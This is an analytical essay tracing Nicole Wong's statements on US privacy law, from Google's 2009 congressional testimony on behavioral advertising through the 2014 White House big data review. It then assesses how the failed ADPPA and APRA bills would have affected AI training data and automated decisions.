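# Nicole Wong on US privacy law as the groundwork for AI regulation

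## Nicole Wong and the call for a federal privacy law in 2009

Nicole Wong is a US technology lawyer who has worked on privacy at two internet companies and in the White House. At Google she rose to vice president and deputy general counsel. She was Twitter's legal director in May 2013, when ITIF (2013), a Washington technology think tank, welcomed her expected move into government. She served as deputy US chief technology officer in 2013 and 2014, when the Obama administration reviewed big data, and has since advised companies. Wellesley College's *Nicole Wong*, an undated profile, lists privacy and AI governance among the subjects she advises on. It also lists her as a board member of the Mozilla Foundation, which promotes an open internet, and an adviser to the Future of Privacy Forum, a privacy policy group.

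In 2006 Wong, speaking for Google, publicly called for a federal consumer privacy law. By 2009 the company wanted a comprehensive one, a single statute that sets rules for personal data across most of the economy. Personal data is information that is linked, or can reasonably be linked, to an identifiable person. Such a law has since also been discussed in policy debates as a possible foundation for rules on AI systems that learn from personal data. How well it would serve that purpose depends on what it contains, and the version Wong described to Congress in 2009 was fairly thin.

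### How US privacy law is built

The United States regulates privacy field by field, through sectoral laws that each cover one kind of record or business, such as credit reports, health records, video rentals or the data that websites collect from children. The Federal Trade Commission, the main federal consumer protection agency, enforces several of these laws. In testimony to Congress in December 2010, it cited the statutes on credit reporting, children's online privacy and commercial email. Outside those fields, the FTC relies on a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, so a company that breaks its own privacy promises can face a federal case even where no privacy statute applies. A company that makes few promises runs less risk of such a case, though the FTC can still act against it for unfair practices.

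States add laws of their own. Wong (2006), in *Calling for federal consumer privacy protection*, a post on Google's blog, described the result as a patchwork quilt, "complex, incomplete, and sometimes contradictory". Privacy lawyers liked the image. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Presentation to the Canada Council of Chief Privacy Officers* (2009) used it too, joking that Canadians, whose own laws were much tidier, wanted to hear about the American quilt out of schadenfreude. The difference had practical effects, because the EU accepted Canada's law as adequate protection for personal data, while US firms had to use workarounds to receive data from Europe.

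Anyone drafting a federal replacement has to decide what happens to the state laws, who enforces the statute, and how much data a company may hold. The statute can preempt, or displace, stricter state rules, or it can leave them in place above a national minimum. A private right of action lets individuals sue over violations instead of waiting for a regulator to act. Data minimization requires an organization to collect and keep only the data it needs for a stated or permitted purpose, whether or not anyone reads its privacy policy.

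That last feature matters for AI because of where developers get training data, the text, images and records from which a model learns. They copy much of it in bulk from public web pages, including people's names, photographs, forum posts and appearances in old news stories. They also license collections from other firms, and some reuse what customers type or upload into their products. Many of the people in the data have never dealt with the developer, so they never see a notice or a consent box.

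### What Google asked for before the hearing

Wong's 2006 post announced that Google was joining a group of US companies in calling for federal legislation. On the same day, 20 June, the House Committee on Energy and Commerce heard testimony from eBay's chief executive and Hewlett-Packard's chief privacy officer at its hearing *Privacy in the Commercial World II* (2006). Wong argued that existing laws protected consumers unevenly and that, at a time of spyware, phishing and identity theft, the lack of a coherent system made enforcement harder for everyone. She also argued that a baseline law would build trust in the internet as a place to talk and do business, which was clearly in Google's interest too.

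The company gave more detail in June 2008, after Representative Joe Barton of Texas, the senior Republican on the same committee, asked about its privacy practices following its purchase of the advertising firm DoubleClick. Alan Davidson, Google's chief lobbyist, replied that a comprehensive law should build consumer trust and protections, make the level of privacy consistent across jurisdictions, and penalise bad actors. Google (2008) repeated these goals in an August letter to House members, then asked them to support self-regulation by the industry.

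Marc Rotenberg, who ran the advocacy group Electronic Privacy Information Center, was unimpressed. He told Reuters, in a story that InternetNews ran as *Google Would Support U.S. Privacy Law* (2008), that companies asking for a "comprehensive" law often want one that preempts stricter state laws, and he named California and New York as states that could lose such laws. Davidson did not mention preemption in his formula. But it is hard to see how privacy could be consistent across jurisdictions while some states kept tougher rules than others, so Rotenberg's suspicion was reasonable.

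### The hearing of 18 June 2009

Two House subcommittees held a joint hearing on behavioral advertising. In a letter to them two days earlier, the FTC (2009) had described the practice as gathering information about what a person does online in order to serve advertising. Wong, by then Google's deputy general counsel, presented the company's position alongside witnesses from Yahoo and Facebook. Her testimony was about advertising, not AI. The printed record, the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Behavioral Advertising* (2012), opens with the chairman, Bobby Rush of Illinois, observing that the country had no federal law on the practice and no general privacy law.

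Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist, explained the mechanism. Suppose he looks up the Washington forecast on a weather site. The page arrives with a blank space for an ad, which his browser requests from an ad service. The service sends the ad along with a cookie, a small file holding a unique code, and records which forecast he wanted. When he then visits a social network that uses the same ad service, his browser sends the code back, and the network passes on his name and his taste for baseball and jazz. The service now offers him tickets to a Washington baseball game. It goes on to buy his credit report, and later learns from a news site that he has been reading about cancer treatments. Felten added that responsible ad services do not do all of this, or even most of it, but his point was that the technology alone would not stop them.

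*Consumer Advocates to Corner Congress with Behavioral Targeting Recommendations* (Boulton, 2009) pointed out that Yahoo and Microsoft had used behavioral targeting for years before Google started in March 2009, under the name "interest-based advertising". Pablo Chavez, a Google policy lawyer, wrote on the morning of the hearing that Wong's most important point would be that consumers need and deserve more transparency and choice. Her opening statement was mostly a product demonstration and did not mention legislation. She showed an "Ads by Google" label that led to an explanation of the ad, and then a page where users could see the interests Google had attached to their browser's cookie. Hers were hybrid cars, movies and real estate, and she deleted movies and added sports. She said that Google kept no categories for health, religion or sexual orientation, and that users could opt out altogether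 with one click.

*House Leaders Moving Closer to Privacy Bill*, from InternetNews, reports that Wong's prepared statement expressed Google's support for a comprehensive federal law that would create "a uniform online and offline framework for privacy". George Radanovich, a California Republican, asked her what "uniform" meant. Wong answered that Congress had passed separate laws for children, health and finance, but that a person online moves from bank to doctor to web service without noticing that different laws apply. She wanted all companies to meet baseline standards for notice to users, user access and control, and data security.

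She later gave a better reason for the law to cover offline business as well. The companies at the witness table all dealt directly with the public and could lose its trust. Others worked out of sight and needed more oversight, she said, because "nobody knows what they do with their data". This part of her case has aged best, because it addresses a problem that competition for users cannot fix. But her own formula of notice, access and control for users does not obviously help people whose data is held by a firm that has no users.

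In her oral testimony, Wong said little about the choices that make a privacy law strong or weak. She did not address whether individuals should be able to sue. When Cliff Stearns of Florida raised the prospect of fifty different state laws, Jeffrey Chester of the Center for Digital Democracy, an advocacy group, replied that he did not want preemption, but Wong did not comment. She described collecting as little data as possible as a design philosophy at Google, but did not propose that Congress require it. When asked which agency should be in charge, she said she felt out of her depth on jurisdiction and that the FTC's enforcement had been effective.

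### Transparency and choice under questioning

Members pressed hardest on what an opt-out did. Anne Toth of Yahoo conceded that her company's opt-out stopped it from using data for targeted ads but not from collecting it. Wong explained that Google gave every user who opted out an identical cookie, and their data went into one pool in which Google could not pick out an individual. Google still received data but no longer tied it to a distinct browser. This did protect users, but less than Wong's opening statement had suggested, when she told members that Google would not collect information for interest-based advertising after an opt-out.

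Rick Boucher of Virginia, who chaired the other subcommittee, then asked whether a law should treat an IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection, as personally identifiable. Wong thought it depended on who held the address, because an internet provider bills the customer and can put a name to the number, while Google cannot do so for someone who has not signed in. Chester wanted IP addresses covered regardless of who held them. Felten's scenario gives some support to the stricter view, since a code that identifies nobody on the weather site is linked to a named man once the social network shares its data about him.

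There was also evidence that few people read privacy policies, which would have been a problem for a law based mainly on notice. Toth said that far less than 1 percent of Yahoo's visitors opened its privacy policy. Wong had no figure for Google, but she agreed that companies had to find something better than a written policy and mentioned the short videos Google had begun to publish.

Steve Scalise of Louisiana asked Wong what happened when someone without a Gmail account emailed someone with one. Wong explained that Google's software scanned messages for spam and viruses and used the same pattern-matching to choose ads, which only the Gmail user saw. She said no human read the mail. She agreed that the software scanned the outsider's words as part of the thread, and suggested that the Gmail user could refuse messages from that person. Scalise objected that the outsider had not agreed to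 this and could not opt out. Wong replied that every webmail service scans mail, though Toth had already said that Yahoo did not do so for advertising. Scalise ran out of time and asked for an answer in writing. According to a note in the printed record, Wong did not respond to the questions members submitted after the hearing.

Nobody in the room was thinking about training data, but a person whose old forum posts end up in an AI model is in roughly the same position as Scalise's outsider. A company processes her words by machine, and she has no account with the company through which to object. The baseline Wong described would have done little to protect either of them.

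### What the companies opposed

Boucher proposed that websites let people opt out of the site's own uses of their data, and get their permission in advance, an opt-in, before outside companies could use the data for their own marketing. InternetNews reported that Google, Yahoo and Facebook opposed any law that set specific restrictions on behavioral targeting, which put them at odds with the opt-in half of his proposal. Charles Curran, who spoke for the advertising networks, argued at the hearing that constant requests for permission would irritate people as they moved from site to site, and that widespread refusal could undermine the revenue that kept many sites free.

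Wong told Boucher that an opt-in can be worthless if a company slips it into a long contract that the customer signs once and forgets. She argued that an opt-out shown repeatedly, next to the ad itself, may give people more control. She was right about bad opt-ins, but she was comparing a badly designed opt-in with a well-designed opt-out. A statute could require an opt-in as prominent as Google's label.

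Consumer groups wanted far more. According to Consumer Watchdog's *Hill Mulls Online Privacy Rules*, their requests included a standard disclosure and opt-in form, a ban on tracking people's health, sexual orientation or finances, and a national do-not-track registry. Chester told the subcommittees that fifteen years of self-regulation had produced only more data collection, and that companies had shortened the time they kept data because the European Union pressed them to.

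These positions show that by a "comprehensive" law, Google in 2009 meant one that would cover a broad range of companies but require little of them. Google could say that its new tools already provided most of what the law would require. The proposal could still have been sincere, because even light rules would have burdened the data dealers Wong had in mind, who offered the public no such tools.

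### Consumer Watchdog's criticism

Three weeks after the hearing, Consumer Watchdog, a nonprofit advocacy group, obtained a slide presentation that Google had prepared for lawmakers and marked "confidential". Consumer Watchdog's *Secret Google Presentation Defends Invasive Behavioral Ads* accused the company of spying on people and compiling dossiers on them without permission. The group also published a copy with mocking annotations by an unnamed industry insider. By that person's count, it took seven clicks to install a permanent opt-out, and Google's 38 privacy videos ran for 3.8 hours. Jamie Court, the group's president, said in The Huffington Post's *Consumer Watchdog Takes On Google As Lawmakers Mull Data Privacy Regulation* that Google knew more about Americans than the FBI did.

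Google responded by publishing the slides itself in a blog post of 9 July, *Interest-based advertising* (2009), which presented them as its materials for Capitol Hill. Consumer Watchdog's *Google snips 'confidential' label from lobbying doc after criticism* reproduces Google's explanation that it had already distributed the slides widely there to help members and their staff understand how it built privacy into its products, and notes drily that the "confidential" label was gone. According to Consumer Watchdog's *Google Is Faulted On Privacy*, the 23 pages were a basic explanation of the ad program, so the secrecy charge had little substance.

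The complaint about clicks has more merit. Wong had told Congress that opting out took one click, which was true for someone already on the right page. She had also said that users had to download and install a browser add-on if they wanted their choice to remain after they cleared their cookies. Consumer Watchdog counted all the steps an ordinary user would have to take. The word "dossiers" is harder to defend, at least for people who had not signed in, because Wong had said under oath that their cookies had no name attached.

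The first question for Congress in the annotated slides was why Google's program was not opt-in. Judy Dugan, the group's research director, proposed a simple button on Google's front page that people could click to agree to tracking. At the end of August, Consumer Watchdog joined the Center for Digital Democracy, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and seven other groups in preparing recommendations for the House committee, which was by then drafting a bill. Boulton expected the groups to ask for mandatory notice of tracking and perhaps an opt-in button, and thought the industry would resist the button because few people would click it without getting something in return.

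## From big data to algorithms: Wong's statements since 2013

Congress had still not passed a general privacy law when Wong joined the White House in June 2013. She had expected to start in July and to work mostly on internet governance and free expression, with some privacy on the side. Then Edward Snowden, a National Security Agency contractor, began to disclose the scale of American surveillance, and the White House asked how soon she could get there. Wong told this story to the journalist Kara Swisher in an interview that appears in edited form in Recode's *Is it time for a ‘slow food’ movement for the internet?* (2018). She spent much of her first months on privacy and surveillance, but she was proudest of her work on the public policy implications of big data.

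### The White House review of 2014

On 17 January 2014, in a speech about reforming signals intelligence, President Obama gave his counselor John Podesta 90 days to study big data and what it meant for privacy. Wong (2014), in *Privacy Workshop to Explore "Big Data" Opportunities, Challenges*, described big data as collections too large, varied or complicated for ordinary tools to gather, keep and analyze properly. The review also covered what companies and agencies do with such data, including their use of learning algorithms, which, like AI systems, adjust themselves to the data they process.

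Wong's signed posts from those months are short and mostly announce events. In *Join the Conversation on Big Data and Privacy* (2014), she invited written comments and said that the subject required "a robust, public conversation". The request drew 76 responses. Its first question was whether existing policy and privacy proposals dealt adequately with big data analytics, but Wong did not offer her own answer. *More Big (Data) Ideas* (2014) describes a workshop at New York University on the social and ethical side of big data, where the public panel discussed genetic data, education and access to finance as well as privacy. Wong gave a keynote there and moderated a discussion with danah boyd of the Data & Society Research Institute. Two weeks later she opened a third workshop, at Berkeley.

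The results appeared on 1 May as the Executive Office of the President's *Big Data* (2014). Podesta and four other senior officials signed the covering letter. The appendix lists Wong first among four "principal staff authors", alongside R. David Edelman, Christopher Kirchhoff and Kristina Costa. It does not identify who wrote which chapters, and the recommendations were the administration's. The report is therefore good evidence of what Wong worked on but weaker evidence of what she believed, although her later pride in the work suggests that she broadly stood by it.

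### The trouble with consent

Since the 1970s, US privacy practice had relied on notice and consent, under which a company tells people what it will collect and they agree or go elsewhere. Podesta's group thought this still worked for most ordinary dealings between a customer and a company, but expected it to fail more often as data moved further from the person who had supplied it.

A family may agree, for example, to a system that measures its electricity use to help manage demand on the grid. The same readings also reveal when people move about the house. Storage is cheap and nobody knows which data will prove valuable, so companies have good reason to keep everything and look for uses later. The family cannot give informed consent to a use that no one has thought of yet. The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which studied the technology in parallel, concluded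 that the benefits of big data defeat notice and consent because they come from "new, non-obvious, unexpectedly powerful uses of data".

Removing names from data gives people limited protection, because an analyst who merges several data sets can often work out who is in them. The White House's *FACT SHEET* on the review calls this the "mosaic effect". Podesta's group judged that techniques for re-identifying people were advancing faster than techniques for hiding their identities, and that investment in combining data far exceeded investment in protecting privacy.

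Data brokers buy and combine records about people they never deal with. Some held profiles of hundreds of millions of consumers, with thousands of details in a single profile, and sorted people into marketing categories such as "Rural and Barely Making It". Wong had worried about these firms in 2009. The group asked brokers to set up a common website where people could see what each firm did and opt out of some marketing uses. The request was modest, since the advertising industry already had something similar and the group itself reported that few people used it.

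The group's larger idea was to focus more on how companies use data and somewhat less on whether they got permission at the start. A company would be responsible for harm caused by its use of data, even if the customer had clicked "agree". The group suggested a "no surprises" rule, under which data collected from a shopper could not unexpectedly be used in a hiring decision. Software could tag data with its permitted uses, and the tags would travel with the data.

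This is a better answer than longer privacy policies, because it takes the burden off people who cannot realistically carry it. It also appeals to companies, which could go on collecting data. But rules about use are harder to enforce than rules about collection, because regulators can often see what a company collects but mostly cannot see how the company uses it. Data that a company never misuses can also leak. The group accepted that large collections made breaches more serious, and it did not propose abandoning limits on collection, but it doubted that such limits were still enough.

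For AI, much depends on how strictly a regulator reads "no surprises". A developer that trains a model on twenty-year-old forum posts would have to argue that the people who wrote them could have expected it, which would be hard. The training would be much easier to justify if the test were whether the benefits of a use outweigh its harms.

### Discrimination without a breach of privacy

Discrimination was the subject on which the review went furthest beyond the 2009 debate. Under federal credit reporting law, a lender that turns someone down because of a credit report must tell them, and they can see the file and correct it. By 2014 companies were also selling scores that fell outside that law and estimated a person's ability to pay, job security or health. The scores were often meant for marketing, but a business could use them much as a lender uses a credit score. The person would not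 know the score existed and could not challenge it.

Such a system can disadvantage a group without using race or any other protected trait. American banks once drew lines around neighborhoods where they refused to lend, a practice known as redlining that shut out Black, Latino, Asian and Jewish families. An algorithm that learns from location or shopping habits can produce similar exclusions on its own. Podesta's group warned that the output of such algorithms can "mask prejudices while maintaining a patina of scientific objectivity".

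The group's most useful example was Street Bump, an app Boston had helped develop that used a phone's motion sensor and location to report bumps in the road. Poor and elderly residents were less likely to carry smartphones, so the app could have directed repairs to richer neighborhoods. The developers noticed this before the launch and gave the app first to city road inspectors, who covered every area equally. The app later recorded 36,992 bumps, and the biggest obstacle for drivers was manholes and utility covers.

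A privacy law would not have caught the flaw in Street Bump, because the people at risk were those whose data the app lacked, not people whose secrets it exposed. A right to correct one's record would help with errors in E-Verify, the federal system that lets employers check whether new staff may work in the country. A 2009 evaluation found that it initially failed to confirm 0.3 percent of eligible citizens but 2.1 percent of eligible non-citizens, and people with several surnames or a changed name had more trouble than others. A comprehensive privacy law could therefore support rules on automated decisions, meaning those that software makes wholly or largely by itself, but it could not replace a duty to check the results for bias.

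The review's recommendations reflected this division. Podesta's group asked federal civil rights and consumer agencies to hire the technical experts they would need to detect discrimination by algorithm, and it made this a separate item from privacy legislation. It also wanted:

- a bill based on the Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights;
- a single national standard for reporting data breaches, in place of 47 state laws;
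- privacy protections for foreigners whose data the US government holds;
- a guarantee that data collected in schools would serve educational purposes;
- an update to the 1986 law on electronic communications, which treated emails differently according to their age and whether anyone had opened them.

In June, Wong and her fellow deputy chief technology officer Nick Sinai signed a White House post, *Big Data, Open Data & the Federal Agencies* (2014), about a follow-up meeting with 40 departments and agencies. They wrote mostly about making government data more widely available, but also mentioned protecting privacy and preventing the use of data to discriminate against vulnerable people.

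### The Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights

In February 2012, the Obama administration published the Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights, a statement of principles rather than a law, based on the fair information practices that had shaped privacy rules since the 1970s. Under these principles, consumers would have control over their data, transparency, security, and access to their records with the ability to correct them, and companies would be held accountable. Two further principles matter more for AI. "Respect for context" meant that companies should use data in ways consistent with the setting where people had provided it. "Focused collection" meant reasonable limits on what companies gather and keep, a mild form of data minimization.

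If enacted, these principles would have gone well beyond the notice, access and security that Wong had asked for on Google's behalf. But Podesta's group was not sure they still suited the technology. It reported that some privacy experts found them flexible enough for big data, while others, especially technologists, had doubts. It therefore asked the Commerce Department to consult the public again, look for a way to include the emphasis on responsible use, and then draft a bill.

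Wong left the White House in August 2014. The administration published a draft bill the following February, and Congress never enacted it.

### The 2018 interview

Wong's longest public discussion of these subjects is her 58-minute podcast with Swisher, which The Verge's *Nicole Wong, former deputy CTO of the United States* (2018) dates to 12 September. They mostly discussed social media, and recorded the podcast shortly before Sheryl Sandberg of Facebook and Jack Dorsey of Twitter were due to testify in Congress about Russian disinformation.

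One chapter of the podcast is about algorithmic "bias", meaning conservative politicians' accusations that Google and Facebook were suppressing their views, rather than bias in housing or credit. President Trump had accused Google of skewing its search results. Swisher said the companies did not discriminate like that. Wong agreed, saying that the ranking was "algorithmically-based" and that nobody there had time to pick between political positions. This is a reasonable answer to a charge of deliberate favoritism, but it would be a poor general defense of algorithms, because the 2014 report she had helped write explained at length how software can treat groups unequally without anyone intending it.

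She was more worried about the proposed remedies. Allowing only verified users onto a platform, or banning whole types of content, would give authoritarian governments the tools they wanted. She warned that China, Russia, Turkey and Saudi Arabia would demand anything the companies built for American democracy.

Wong had testified to Congress five times by then, and had a fairly low opinion of hearings as a way to make law. She thought they could put pressure on executives, teach lawmakers and the public about a problem, and hold companies to a schedule. But she thought they were the wrong place to devise a solution, and that members often used them to assign blame. She wanted Congress to settle the easy cases first, through legislation or otherwise, and then work through the hard ones. The written questions that followed her 2009 appearance went unanswered, which supports her view.

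Wong told Swisher that the most important lesson of her time in government was that the public sector had too few people who understood technology. Officials tended to assume that a technologist was there "to fix the email servers", when they needed one in the room while they made policy. Computer science graduates could earn more elsewhere, and the country had not taught them that they ought to serve. But she thought congressional questions had improved a lot over the previous five years. Swisher, who had shouted at her television during Mark Zuckerberg's testimony that spring, was not persuaded.

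This was close to what Podesta's group had recommended for the civil rights agencies. Under any AI or privacy law, a regulator cannot enforce a limit on how companies use data if nobody on its staff can tell what a model does with that data.

### A "slow food movement" for the internet

Talking about content moderation, Wong said that at Google she had sometimes spent a day on a difficult video, and had asked colleagues in India what it would mean there. She had heard that by 2018 moderators had four or five seconds for each controversial item, and she wondered whether it was time for "a slow food movement for the Internet". Recode took its headline from that phrase.

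When Swisher asked how that would work, Wong said that Google's early search engineers had aimed for comprehensiveness, relevance and speed. In the mid-2000s, with the rise of social networks and behavioral advertising, the industry kept speed but replaced the other two goals with personalization and engagement. Personalized results offer more of what the user already likes rather than a relevant answer to the user's question, and outrage turned out to keep people on the site. She suggested accuracy, authenticity and context as new goals, and called this a personal view.

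She acknowledged that with a slower internet, news of the protests in Ferguson, Missouri, might have taken longer to spread, and movements such as Black Lives Matter or the uprising in Cairo's Tahrir Square might have had more trouble getting started. She did not say who would make companies change their goals, and she proposed no law to do it. Later, when the conversation turned to ethics, she said she could not imagine a company holding back a product until it understood the ethical consequences, at least not if the country wanted its companies to stay innovative. If companies don't hold products back, it is hard to see how the internet would slow down.

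By 2018 Wong was describing behavioral advertising, which she had defended to Congress nine years earlier, as part of what had gone wrong.

### What she said about AI

Zuckerberg had told Congress that Facebook would increasingly use AI to deal with harmful content, which bothered Wong. She told Swisher that AI could help, but that people who did not know how machine learning works might take it for a complete solution, and that a poor system would "replicate all the mistakes we're currently making". She also worried that executives would use AI as cover. She thought someone had to look at the material and make the moral decision, whether it concerned child abuse or the persecution of the Rohingya in Myanmar, and that it was wrong to leave that decision to software because you would have "delegated your morality to a machine".

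Her one concrete proposal was that companies should label bots, including voice systems like one Google had recently demonstrated, so that people know whether they are dealing with a human. She also praised AI Now, a group she advised that researches the social effects of AI, and thought technology companies needed more sociologists.

Wong's only remark connecting data rules to AI development came when the conversation turned to China. According to Recode's full transcript, she said that strong AI needs a lot of data, and that an authoritarian government can get it by ordering facial recognition for everyone. In the United States or Europe, she said, a developer has to get consent, which people can later withdraw, "which means we'll be slower". She did not mind being slower in itself, but she feared that China would develop strong AI first and that its technology would become the world's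 standard. She tentatively suggested that other countries agree on acceptable uses of AI and leave China as the outlier.

In that passage Wong treated privacy law mainly as a handicap, though one she was willing to accept. She also overstated the American rules, since the United States had no general federal requirement of consent in 2018 and a developer could collect a great deal from public web pages without asking anyone. An international agreement on acceptable uses would resemble the 2014 review's approach, but she did not suggest that a national privacy law should come first.

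A better argument for limiting collection came up when she discussed Google's decision to enter China in the 2000s. She said the company decided not to have users there sign in so that it could never be forced to hand one over to the government. Rules on use would have given those users little protection, because the government they feared could override those rules. The same reasoning applies to AI companies that store what people type into their products, though Wong did not extend it to them.

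### After 2018

*Talking Tech Regulation, Privacy and Free Speech with “The Decider”, Nicole Wong*, a podcast published by the investment firm Battery Ventures on 26 July 2019, covered privacy and the ethics of facial recognition. According to the host's summary, people felt an "asymmetry of power" because large companies controlled their data, and this might lead to more regulation. The 2014 report had used the same phrase about those who hold data and those who supply it. The summary also repeats Wong's complaint about the lack of technology officials in the administration. It does not connect facial recognition, or AI generally, to the case for a privacy statute.

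Credo AI, an AI governance company, listed Wong among the speakers and attendees of its 2024 Responsible AI Leadership Summit, with a biography describing her work on privacy, content and regulatory strategy. Searches found no record of what she said there, and no statement by her from 2019 to 2026 that rules for AI should rest on a comprehensive privacy law.

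## Federal privacy bills and state laws, 2018 to 2026

Searches found no statement by Wong on a named federal privacy bill or any state privacy law. The closest was in an interview transcribed in Recode's *Full Q&A* (2018), where she discussed a new federal law that removed some of the legal immunity websites had in sex-trafficking cases. She expected people to "start chipping away" at the rest of that immunity, and thought the existing legal categories did not fit companies like Facebook.

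Others have directly linked privacy law to AI regulation. Mozilla, whose foundation's board includes Wong, endorsed the American Data Privacy and Protection Act (ADPPA), a 2022 federal bill, and wanted privacy legislation "at the forefront of the AI regulatory framework". No source found shows whether Wong had a part in that position. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported in *US House subcommittee hearing dives into privacy, AI legislative recommendations* that former FTC chair Jon Leibowitz wanted Congress to pass a privacy law before an AI law and warned against letting the states write a patchwork of AI rules in the meantime.

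Leibowitz was talking about the order of legislation. A privacy law's effect on AI would depend on its clauses.

### What the two bills would have done about AI

The ADPPA and its 2024 successor, the American Privacy Rights Act (APRA), both relied heavily on data minimization, which Wong had not asked Congress for in 2009. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, H.R. 8152* (2022), the ADPPA let a company collect, use or pass on personal data only as far as was "reasonably necessary and proportionate" to provide a service the person had requested, unless it had one of seventeen permissible purposes. ITIF's *How to Improve the American Privacy Rights Act* (2024) describes a similar rule in APRA. According to the podcast Technically Optimistic (2024), APRA had sixteen permitted purposes, including data security, market research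 and even targeted advertising to people who had not opted out.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *American Data Privacy and Protection Act* (2022) would have let a company that runs a chatbot store a customer's conversation so that she could return to it. To train its next model on what she had typed, the company would have had to argue that the training was necessary for the service she had requested, or find a permitted purpose that covered it. If it relied on her consent instead, the bill's strict definition would have required it to ask in a separate, prominent notice, make refusing take no more steps than accepting, and ask again before using the data for a new purpose. These consent rules would have dealt with Wong's 2009 complaint about opt-ins hidden in long contracts.

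The drawback of a list of purposes is that it must be written in advance. Brandon Pugh of the R Street Institute, a think tank, told the podcast that companies might have legitimate uses that weren't on APRA's list, and mentioned letting the FTC add to it. The 2014 White House review had started from the same uncertainty but leaned towards judging companies by what they did with data. A list better protects the person who supplied the data, but it will block some harmless uses.

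The ADPPA had a much larger gap for training data because its definition of covered data excluded "publicly available information". Its limits on collection would probably have had little effect on a developer that copied twenty-year-old posts from an open forum. The exclusion did not cover inferences that revealed sensitive facts, so a company that used public posts to infer someone's illness could still have come under the bill. But for ordinary scraped text, the ADPPA would have added little to the baseline Wong described in 2009.

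APRA was stronger on data transfers between private parties. It covered data linkable to a person's device, including persistent identifiers, which largely settled the old argument about cookies and IP addresses in favor of the stricter side. It set special rules for sixteen categories of sensitive data, and companies generally needed express consent before passing this data to a third party. According to the Congressional Research Service (2024), the categories included health, genetic and financial information, precise location, and information about anyone under 17. The FTC could have added more categories. Both bills also required data brokers to register and let people tell all of them to stop collecting data. These rules would have covered the firms that had worried Wong in 2009.

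The ADPPA's rules on algorithms went well beyond privacy. The bill would have barred most companies from using personal data to discriminate by race, gender and other protected traits. The largest data holders would have had to assess their algorithms, describe their efforts to reduce harm, and send the results to the FTC. The definition of an algorithm included software that merely "facilitates human decision-making", so a bank could not have avoided the rules by having a clerk approve the computer's answer.

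The bill still had large exceptions. It did not apply to governments, so it would not have covered the federal E-Verify system, one of the 2014 review's main examples of software that treated groups unequally. Covered data also excluded information about a job applicant that a prospective employer collects during hiring and uses only for that purpose. The bill counted buying data as collecting it, so this exclusion would have largely exempted software that ranks applicants, whether the employer gave it their application forms or profiles bought from a data broker.

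APRA's drafters addressed automated decisions more directly. Pugh said they first tied the assessments to specific harms, then switched to "consequential decisions", such as those on housing, employment, credit and health care. A certified independent auditor would have carried out the assessments. Early drafts also let people opt out of having an algorithm make, or help make, such a decision about them.

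### How both bills failed

On 20 July 2022, the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the ADPPA by 53 votes to 2. The full House never voted on it. Maria Cantwell, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, saw "major enforcement holes" in the bill. She and Senator Brian Schatz also wanted a broader duty of loyalty. The duty in her own bill would have banned uses of data likely to injure the person concerned. Forty-eight public interest groups urged Speaker Nancy Pelosi in an August letter to hold a vote, calling the bill a "meaningful compromise".

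Brookings' *Will California be the death of national privacy legislation* puts most of the blame on California. State officials lobbied hard against the bill because it would displace much of California's law, and Pelosi, who was from California, sided with them. LegiScan's *US HB8152* (2022) shows the bill reaching the House calendar on 30 December, four days before that Congress ended.

Two years later, Cantwell and the House committee's Republican chair, Cathy McMorris Rodgers, unveiled APRA. In Fortune's view (2024), a comprehensive law was suddenly plausible because Cantwell, a leading critic of the previous bill, was sponsoring this one. This time, Republican leaders opposed the bill. *American Privacy Rights Act*, an article on Kris Yotam's wiki, recounts that the drafters cut the civil rights protections and AI rules to satisfy Republicans, and preempted fewer state laws to satisfy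 Democrats. They introduced the revised bill on 25 June 2024. According to Hunton's *House Committee Postpones Markup Amid New Privacy Bill Updates*, the House cancelled the committee session planned for two days later, reportedly with little notice.

Party leaders had reportedly signaled that the bill would not advance whatever the committee did. Steve Scalise, by then the House majority leader, named private lawsuits as a sticking point. He had pressed Wong in 2009 about the person whose emails Google scanned even though that person had not agreed to it. The bill expired in January 2025.

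The cuts to APRA suggest that a privacy law will not automatically lead to AI rules. Its sponsors removed nearly everything about algorithms and still had a comprehensive privacy bill. Its data minimization rules would have limited some training on personal data, but the bill no longer included the protections written for people refused a mortgage by software.

### A floor or a single standard

The ADPPA would have displaced state laws "covered by" its provisions, including the comprehensive privacy laws of California, Colorado, Connecticut, Utah and Virginia. It exempted sixteen categories of state law and several named statutes, such as the Illinois law on biometric data, and it let California's privacy agency enforce the federal rules. The Markup reported that the agency still voted to oppose the bill, and that ten state attorneys general wanted a federal "floor, not a ceiling", meaning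 a minimum that states could exceed. The Electronic Frontier Foundation objected to freezing the states' power to respond to unforeseen problems.

Representative Anna Eshoo, whose district included much of Silicon Valley, made the same case against APRA. She told Technically Optimistic that Congress had let states build on the Clean Air Act, the Clean Water Act and the federal health privacy law. The Clean Air Act is a less clear-cut precedent than she suggested, because it generally stops states from setting their own emission standards for new cars but lets California seek a waiver. A privacy law could include a similar exception, but if it covered only California, companies would face two standards.

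Supporters of a single standard point to the cost of complying with many laws. Pugh thought the patchwork of laws was especially hard on small and medium-sized firms. In ITIF's *No State Should Stand in the Way of Privacy Protections*, Daniel Castro replied to Pelosi that the ADPPA was an imperfect compromise but would give every American basic rights. Lee (2022), testifying for the Future of Privacy Forum, considered the bill more comprehensive than any of the five state laws then enacted. California's complaint could still be right, because a bill can be broader overall and yet weaken particular rights.

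The patchwork may also be less varied than it appears. Butler (2025), in Senate testimony for the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), traced many of the state laws to a Washington State bill that technology companies had lobbied to weaken in 2019. The bill failed, but Virginia passed a version in 2021 and industry urged other states to copy it. In Butler's view, the exceptions in Virginia's law "swallow the rules". If he is right about the copying, much of the extra cost comes from a few stricter states, and preemption would mainly free companies from those states' rules.

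The stakes are higher for AI because a developer usually trains one model for the whole country, so one state's strict rule on training data would in effect apply everywhere. A website, by contrast, can show Californians a different button. For Eshoo's side, this is a reason to protect the states' powers, because a single state could improve things for everyone. The best argument for leaving rules on training data to Congress is that one state's legislature could otherwise set national policy for people who never elected it.

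### Who can sue

Cantwell's complaint about the ADPPA's enforcement had some basis. The bill's private right of action would have started two years after enactment. Before suing, people would have had to notify the FTC or their state attorney general, and in some cases give the company a chance to fix the problem. The bill would have voided arbitration agreements only for people under 18, so companies could have kept many adults out of court through their terms of service.

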